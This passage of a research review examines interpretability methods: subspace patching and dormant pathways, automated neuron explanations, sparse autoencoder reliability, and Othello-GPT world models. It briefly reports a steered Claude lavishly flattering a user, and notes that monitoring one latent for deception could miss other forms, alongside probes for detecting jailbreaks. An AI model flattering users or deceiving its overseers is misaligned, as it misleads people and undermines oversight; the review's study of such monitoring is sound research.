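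This distinction only makes sense if the three units are the right parts to consider. The preprint's appendix rotates the hidden layer so that $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes one of the new axes. The network still computes the same function, but this axis now carries the signal, and the other two are disconnected and dormant respectively. The old $h_3$ is now a mixture of those two, which is the combination that produces an illusion. The mathematics of this small network does not favour either description.

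In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP with the residual stream that bypasses it. Makelov and colleagues reject such mixing because heads and MLPs appear to do different kinds of work, so explanations that treat them separately are simpler. The rest of circuit research makes the same reasonable assumption, and if it holds, the evidence favours their reading of the layer 8 MLP. A direction that works just as well when the MLP's weights are random explains little about what GPT-2 small does with two names, though that may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

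### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS only rotates a layer's activations before patching, because many researchers assume that networks represent features as directions. The underlying theory of causal abstraction also allows curved and much more complicated maps, and some representations may require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow such maps, then under certain assumptions some map will make any algorithm for a task match any network that solves it, so a match no longer shows which algorithm the network uses.

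The assumptions are fairly mild. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the inputs from the activations and make each patch produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

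The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn such maps with reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations matched the two-step algorithm less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which could suggest where the network computes its intermediate results. This difference disappeared with the maps learned by reversible networks, which also matched the algorithm to an untrained network with more than 80% accuracy.

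The indirect-object experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose single variable is the order in which the names appear. The flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's performance much more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

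The flexible maps never matched an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, probably because even these maps were not complex enough. A map that had seemed to match the indirect-object algorithm also failed when the training and test sentences contained different names.

Restricting the search to rotations avoids the theorem, but it requires assuming that the network represents the variable linearly, which the experiment might otherwise have tested. The restriction also doesn't solve the problem of dormant pathways, since all of Makelov and colleagues' examples use linear directions.

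Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map of this kind exists, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. A child who really compares two pairs by the two-step algorithm should do as well with arrows as with faces, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. A map that depends on features that aren't part of how the system works gives no reason to expect this kind of generalization.

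This position is more compatible with Makelov and colleagues' concern than the reply was. A dormant pathway can support a claim about implementation, but it is a poor basis for predicting how the model will behave on new inputs, because the model does not use the pathway when processing them.

### Checks that both sides accept

Both teams recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on different ones. Makelov and colleagues found that a direction trained on only two names worked much better on its training prompts than on others. But in the name-order experiment, the MLP direction had some effect even on new prompts, so passing this check does not rule out a dormant pathway.

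Both teams tried the residual stream as well as the MLP, and the results, 70% or more in the residual stream and about 4% in the MLP, made it clear where the signal was. The published paper, which Geiger co-wrote, recommends learning directions in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and gathering evidence beyond the effect on the final answer. Wu and colleagues did some of this by tracing the order signal through individual heads. They found that accuracy fell most when they left out the two layer 8 heads that Wang and colleagues had linked to the signal, but those two alone gave less than 20% accuracy, so other heads seem to contribute as well. They caution that such evidence should come from interventions, not correlations.

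Random weights provide another control. Makelov and colleagues used them for a single MLP, and according to Sutter and colleagues, the original work on DAS also found above-chance accuracy in some random networks. The score to report is therefore how much better a direction in the trained network performs than one learned the same way in an untrained network.

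## What a neuron or a learned feature stands for

In distributed alignment search, researchers choose a variable and look for a direction that carries it. In much other work, they start with a unit inside the network, such as a single neuron, and try to find out what it stands for. The usual method is to collect the texts on which the unit is most active and look for what they have in common.

Suppose those texts all mention days of the week. A researcher could then make any of three claims, each stronger than the last:

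1. The unit responds to days of the week. It is active on at least some texts that mention them.
2. The unit responds only to days of the week. When it is active, a day of the week is nearly always present.
3. The model itself computes with this unit. Later parts of the model use its activity as their signal for days of the week, and the unit is not just one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations.

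The texts that activate a unit most strongly are good evidence only for the first claim. They leave out every text that activates the unit weakly or moderately, and they don't show what the rest of the model does with the unit's activation.

Researchers call the property in the second claim specificity. A unit has another property, sensitivity, if it is active whenever the concept is present. A unit can have either property without the other.

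### One neuron in several collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues sorted sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the top ones were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among Wikipedia sentences, the top ones began with dates and described events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

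Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections.

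The team also tried random directions in BERT's activation space, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Both annotators found patterns for 82% of them, about the same share as for neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's representation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a theme, but that theme may have little to do with the direction itself. Some directions had a steadier meaning, with certain words becoming more and more common along them. The experiment covers only one model and the activations at a special token that summarises the sentence, but it shows that a consistent set of top examples is weak evidence of what a direction represents.

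### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect each one by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 received texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

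The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in the version of GPT-2 they studied. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which the team took to mean that each explanation accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activity.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these top explanations. They had GPT-3.5 list words that each explanation covers, put those words into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and checked whether the explanation covered them.

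On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that their explanations covered. Of the words on which they fired, the explanations covered only 50%. The "days of the week" neuron, for example, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The two percentages combine into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

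$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.50}{0.64 + 0.50} \approx 0.56$$

Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations captured something real about these neurons. But within this group, explanations that got higher scores from GPT-4 were not more accurate, and the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1.

The original score could miss these errors because it used only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts does, the chance of that is

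$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one text in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. The explanation would usually get a perfect score even though the neuron ignores half of the years the explanation names.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons in the way their explanations describe. If a neuron encodes the year, then copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001". They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, on groups of neurons chosen based on their explanations. In most tasks, these groups had no more effect than random neurons. Neurons for numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words. This last comparison is a little unfair because the researchers chose the better-performing group using the test sentences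 themselves, so the comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence.

Changing one neuron did not change the answer as predicted in any of the tasks tested. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons together produced 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. A single neuron therefore seems to be the wrong unit for these concepts, even when its label is good.

OpenAI warned in its summary that its explanations of neurons describe only a correlation between the text and a neuron's activity, and might fail on unfamiliar text. It also noted that a neuron active on full stops could be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter, or counting sentences.

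### From neurons to a learned dictionary

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Only a few features are present in any one text, so the directions seldom interfere with each other.

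If so, it might be possible to recover the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) expresses the hope that the method can "recover the network's features". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with two parts. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

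ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from a dictionary of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the corresponding number:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

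The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to use few directions at a time. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term accounts for what the directions mean or how the language model uses the activation.

Many papers call the dictionary's entries "features", which takes for granted that the model has them too. The more neutral word is "latents".

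### What Anthropic claimed

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents. They argued in detail for their interpretations of a few latents, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. This share was 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest.

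Removing the latent made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, and setting it to a high value made the model produce Arabic text. A dictionary trained on a second transformer, with a different random seed, contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. The researchers said they had picked these examples because they were easy to analyse.

In a broader test, one of the researchers graded neurons and latents without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. Scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable. This test is much better evidence than a list of top examples, and the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons has held up well.

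The paper took "an agnostic position" on whether the model itself is made of such features. But it also suggested that features exist in some sense beyond individual models, and conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features". Smaller dictionaries would then give a coarser summary of the same set.

Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they set a latent for flattery to five times its highest normal value, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

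As with subspace patching, such control doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, especially since these values are far outside the usual range. The team cautioned that even if forcing a latent makes Claude produce hateful text, Claude might not write it otherwise.

The paper lists many other limits. The dictionaries may have left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest one, 65% of latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model, and had no principled way to judge whether a dictionary was right. It also said the work did not show that any feature was useful for safety. The 2023 paper had set out to show that its example latents were sensitive as well as specific, but the 2024 paper set out to show only that each latent was specific and influenced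 behaviour.

### Latents that fall silent

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied sensitivity using a task with clear answers, naming the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

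The SAE's training objective rewards this arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and "short" by a direction $t$, perpendicular and both of length 1. The activation for "short" is then $s + t$. An SAE can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

| Latents that fire on "short" | Reconstruction error | Activity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for $s$ and one for $t$ | 0 | $2\lambda$ |
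| A single one pointing along $s + t$ | 0 | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

Activating only the "short" latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating both latents, so the SAE learns to keep the "starts with S" latent off when the word is "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In artificial data with four known features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stayed off whenever the more specific one was present.

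The researchers also checked that the language model uses the absorbed information. The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent would, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it changed the model's answer for "short" far more than ablating any other latent. Ablating only the part of it that doesn't point in the "starts with S" direction made no significant difference.

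Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. Larger dictionaries and stronger pressure towards sparsity made it more common. No SAE latent matched a plain linear probe at detecting first letters. The study covers only spelling, and its measure of absorption stops working in later layers. The measure probably underestimates the problem because it counts only clear cases.

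Bricken and colleagues had already noticed gaps like this. Their Arabic latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead. Absorption explains why such gaps are systematic. A latent with these gaps can still be specific, but anyone who monitors a single latent for deception could miss forms of deception that have their own latents.

The same difficulty arises with other training objectives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

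### Dictionaries that disagree

If SAEs recover the units in which a model computes, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. They matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximise average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

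Dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but some unshared ones had good explanations too. One unshared latent, which fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had an explanation score of 0.865, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary was unrelated. So a latent with a readable label may not appear in another training run.

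How much SAEs disagree depends on their type. Those with the penalty described above were more consistent than TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement for smaller dictionaries of the older type. Longer training also helped, but it may not fully solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

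Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. If each dictionary contained a different sample from a very large set of true features, one would expect larger ones to overlap more, unless their extra latents were mostly rare features. The sampling explanation does fit the Arabic latents that turned up in two separate models, and Templeton and colleagues' guess that they had found only a small fraction of the features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

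### Larger dictionaries are not always finer

The size of a dictionary also changes what its latents mean. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, which had 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more. Latents could merge as well as split from one size to the next.

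Feature splitting is consistent with the conjecture that an idealised set of features exists, since a larger dictionary could just be drawing finer distinctions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs converge on a complete list of indivisible features. They first inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some added information the smaller dictionary lacked, so it was incomplete.

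They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. If the latents were indivisible, the meta-SAE should have found no simpler parts, but it often broke them down into combinations that resembled latents from a smaller dictionary. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work with meta-SAEs in which a latent for "Einstein" split into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

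The larger dictionary can therefore be both more complete and less elementary, and no size suits every purpose. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a size to suit the task, or looking for the model's own units by another method. Their result does not prove that the model lacks a latent for Einstein. A model might compute with a direction that can also be written as a sum of others, but finding that direction with an SAE is not enough to establish that it does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports polysemanticity and redundancy that existing evaluations had missed.

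### Readable latents in a random network

Random weights are a useful control for SAEs as well as for subspace patching. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to transformers with random weights and used language models to explain and score the latents. The procedure seemed to work about as well as it did on trained transformers.

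Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 and drawn a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on its activations. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

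The two results may be compatible. Even a random network turns different tokens into different activations, so an SAE can find a latent for "file" in it. The explanation "the word 'file'" predicts that latent's activity almost perfectly, so it receives full credit under automatic scoring. A person looking through the same dictionary would notice that it contains little else of interest.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga also blames the automatic explanations more than the SAEs, and mentions that SAEs did better in small networks where researchers know which concepts the inputs contain. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it concedes that a score can't show that a latent reflects something the model learned if the score is as high for a random network as for a trained one. Patterns in top examples have the same limitation,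 as work on random directions in BERT had shown four years earlier.

### Comparison with simple probes

Latents could be useful even if they are not the model's own units. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team had once made scaling SAEs one of its two main goals.

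The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Probes that read only a few meaningful latents coped worse with the new jailbreaks than ordinary linear probes, which read the whole activation, needed little compute and worked very well. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe that reads only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

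A broader parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared probes on SAE latents with other methods under difficult conditions. The SAE probes sometimes performed best on single datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, until the researchers achieved similar results without them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which early results for SAEs looked good, but the advantage disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline.

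These results measure how useful latents are, and are weaker evidence about whether latents are real units of the model. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, which an SAE never sees, so it could outperform a latent that is a genuine feature. Smith and colleagues also became less confident in the argument that had led them to expect an advantage from SAEs. But the results do remove one reason for believing that latents are real units, which was that it would explain why SAEs work so well in practice.

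### Better training and less ambitious uses

Some researchers responded by improving the SAEs. The standard sparsity penalty makes active latents weaker than they should be, a bias called shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) introduced a design with a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

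Improvements of this kind have not solved the problems above. The released SAEs in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption already used a newer design, and TopK SAEs agree less across random seeds than older designs do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Other designs change what the dictionary is trained to do. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation and not just a state. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for this approach. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant for features spread over several layers. Researchers are also still looking for basic units, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic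 Features* (2026) cites methods for learning features at several levels of generality and for making dictionaries more stable.

The position paper "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts" offers a different reply, which gives up the claim about the model's own units. A probe needs someone to name the concept first, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues offer some support for this. They built directions from the same few examples that had led them to a latent, but they couldn't interpret those directions and mostly couldn't steer Claude with them, even where steering with the latent worked. They didn't know whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

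*BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on descriptions of words in context, combined with the probabilities that different language models assign to those words. Its latents pick out kinds of text on which one model does better than another. Because the SAE isn't trained on the internal states of the models being compared, its latents don't need to be units in which those models compute. Researchers can check directly whether a performance gap is real, and a real gap would remain even if another dictionary grouped the text differently.

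### A readable label as proof of meaning

The stronger claims relied on a loose standard, in which researchers took the examples that most activated a unit, found a label that fit them, and treated that label as the unit's meaning. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations but have several at weaker ones. Their tests of specificity, like those of Huang and colleagues, were stricter. These tests involved sampling the whole range of activity and looking for words that activate a unit but don't fit its label.

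High activity is also a poor guide to which latents the model uses. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents whose removal most reduced Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" included ones for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect, so a researcher who read just the labels of the most active latents would have missed most of the influential ones. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

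Ablation can show that a latent matters for an answer. To show that it is the model's own unit, a researcher would also have to show that it predicts the effects of new interventions better than latents learned with other random seeds and dictionary sizes.

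## When a decodable board or map counts as a world model

A neuron or a latent is supposed to stand for one property of the input. Other well-known claims concern something larger, a whole situation that a network keeps track of, such as the position of every disc on a game board. Researchers call this a world model, and they have used the term for at least four different findings:

- A probe can read the state of the board from the network's activations.
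- The network uses that state, so changing it inside the network changes the output to match.
- The network updates the state by general rules, such as one procedure for flipping discs that works anywhere on the board.
- The network's behaviour is coherent, meaning that everything it outputs fits one possible board or map.

None of these guarantees the next. The research on the game of Othello shows how far they can come apart.

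### The board inside Othello-GPT

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some computation.

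In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as "C4", and the network was never given a board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

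The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

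*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that probes this flexible may have computed the board state themselves. The poor results on the untrained network partly answer this concern, and the editing experiments answer it better. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations partway through a prediction until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then let the network finish. They compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the network's top predictions, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Measured against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

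So Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. Dormant pathways, which complicate subspace patching, are less of a concern here because the researchers fitted the probes to the board, not to the network's moves. They chose the layers that gave the best results but did not otherwise search for an edit that would produce the right output.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model's representation of the board looked nonlinear only because of how the squares were labelled. They relabelled each occupied square as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black and white.

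A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let $m$ be 1 for a square that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = t \cdot m$$

A linear probe can only form a weighted sum of $t$ and $m$, and no weighted sum separates black from white in all four cases. A small neural network can compute their product, so Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could have computed the colours from a network that represented only ownership and whose turn it was. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognises those and guesses the colour of the rest would get roughly three quarters right, which is consistent with the 75%.

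The new code also made editing simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older, more elaborate method. Nanda and colleagues say their results add to the earlier work and do not contradict it. The results do strengthen its main claim, because a linear probe can compute much less on its own than a nonlinear one, but they contradict its claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear.

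They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The order should be the opposite if the network first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the network seems to use the board alongside some quicker route. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rough check of the surroundings may be enough.

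Later replications mostly confirm that the board is decodable. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with stricter baselines, including a board on which no disc ever changes colour. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" covered 92% of the distance between that baseline and a perfect score, so it must be picking up captures as well as where each player has moved. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, find that the probe directions for the squares share a structure in which square and colour are distinct concepts. These results make the finding more general, but they don't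 explain how a network derives the board from the moves.

### Many local rules

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda expected many early circuits to work together to compute one world model, and many later circuits to use it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the procedure that computes this model and found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board and usually, but not always, correct.

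*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note accompanying their post, describes one of these rules. A4 is on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 are the next three cells inwards. When the opponent has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, a neuron in the network's second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". One first-layer neuron detects the move A4. Another blocks the rule if B4 is still empty, using three attention heads that check whether "B4" occurs earlier in the list of moves.

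The rule often works because a disc at A4 often captures the discs in that line. But it may capture discs along the edge or a diagonal instead, and the rule doesn't check for that. In a sample of 50 games, this happened when the opponent played A4:

| State of B4 and C4 after the move | Games | The neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Active | Correct |
| At least one empty | 6 | Inactive | Correct |
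| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Active | Wrong at first |

In the last seven games, other parts of the network corrected the mistake within the next few layers. The rule is also only one of several influences. In the game where the researcher first noticed it, the rule accounted for 20 to 25% of the change in the network's representation of C4 between the first two layers.

Lin and colleagues found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. A move is legal if it completes one of 1,036 patterns, each a line of opposing discs with one of the player's own at the far end. In layers 4 to 6, some neurons each respond to patterns for a single move, and together they detected 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly. Ablating one of these neurons usually made its move a little less likely and hardly affected other moves.

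Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees with at most four questions in a row predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing such neurons with their trees barely affected the network's accuracy, while removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

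Singh and colleagues also disabled only the neurons for one pattern. For the 48 squares outside the central block, this cut a move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but in most cases the network still had other support for the move. The researchers acknowledge that they are missing some of the mechanisms.

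In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposes that attention layers copy the colour of each square from earlier moves. He calls this a rough approximation of what happens. His tests disproved his theory of how the MLPs determine which discs to flip. He regards his results as possible mild evidence against the account based on individual neurons.

### Whether local rules can be an algorithm

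Lin and colleagues' report was interim, and they could not rule out that the network also learns one compact algorithm. Commenters on their post questioned how sharp the distinction is between such an algorithm and a collection of local checks. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine ran them all at once, someone without the source code might see only a mass of unrelated tests.

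Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time over a game that can last 60 moves. It also can't start from the finished board for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, after the early layers that would need it for the current move have run. Forming partial answers and correcting them in later layers may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

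One commenter borrowed a criterion from the theory of parallel circuits, under which a large collection of rules counts as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them. The 1,036 legal patterns easily meet this criterion, because one sentence in the rule book generates them. The rules that update the board are harder to judge. The A4 rule ignores who owned B4 and C4, so it is not a piece of the real rule, but it could still be one instance of a template that the network repeats across the board. Finding many local rules is therefore weak evidence against a world model, though it would be stronger evidence if the rules had nothing in common.

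Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. The earlier figure of 0.01% counts only the network's top prediction. Probes could decode from the activations whether a move was legal and, if not, whether the player had chosen an occupied square, failed to enclose a disc or moved out of turn. The paper leaves to future work whether the network uses that information.

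### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network's behaviour can be tested without settling what happens inside the network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat a world as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A network has recovered that world if it allows exactly the continuations that the world allows from every state, regardless of how that state was reached.

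Checking only the next move is a poor test of whether a network has a world model. Suppose Connect Four were played on seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid was full. A program that picked columns at random would have no information about the board, yet its next move would be legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests with longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network tells them apart.

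They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, one using only shortest routes and another using random walks. They also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had released, one trained on random legal games and the other on games from human championships. As a practical check, they replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, like detours on a taxi ride, and counted how many routes or games still contained only legal moves.

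| Network | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | Over 99.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

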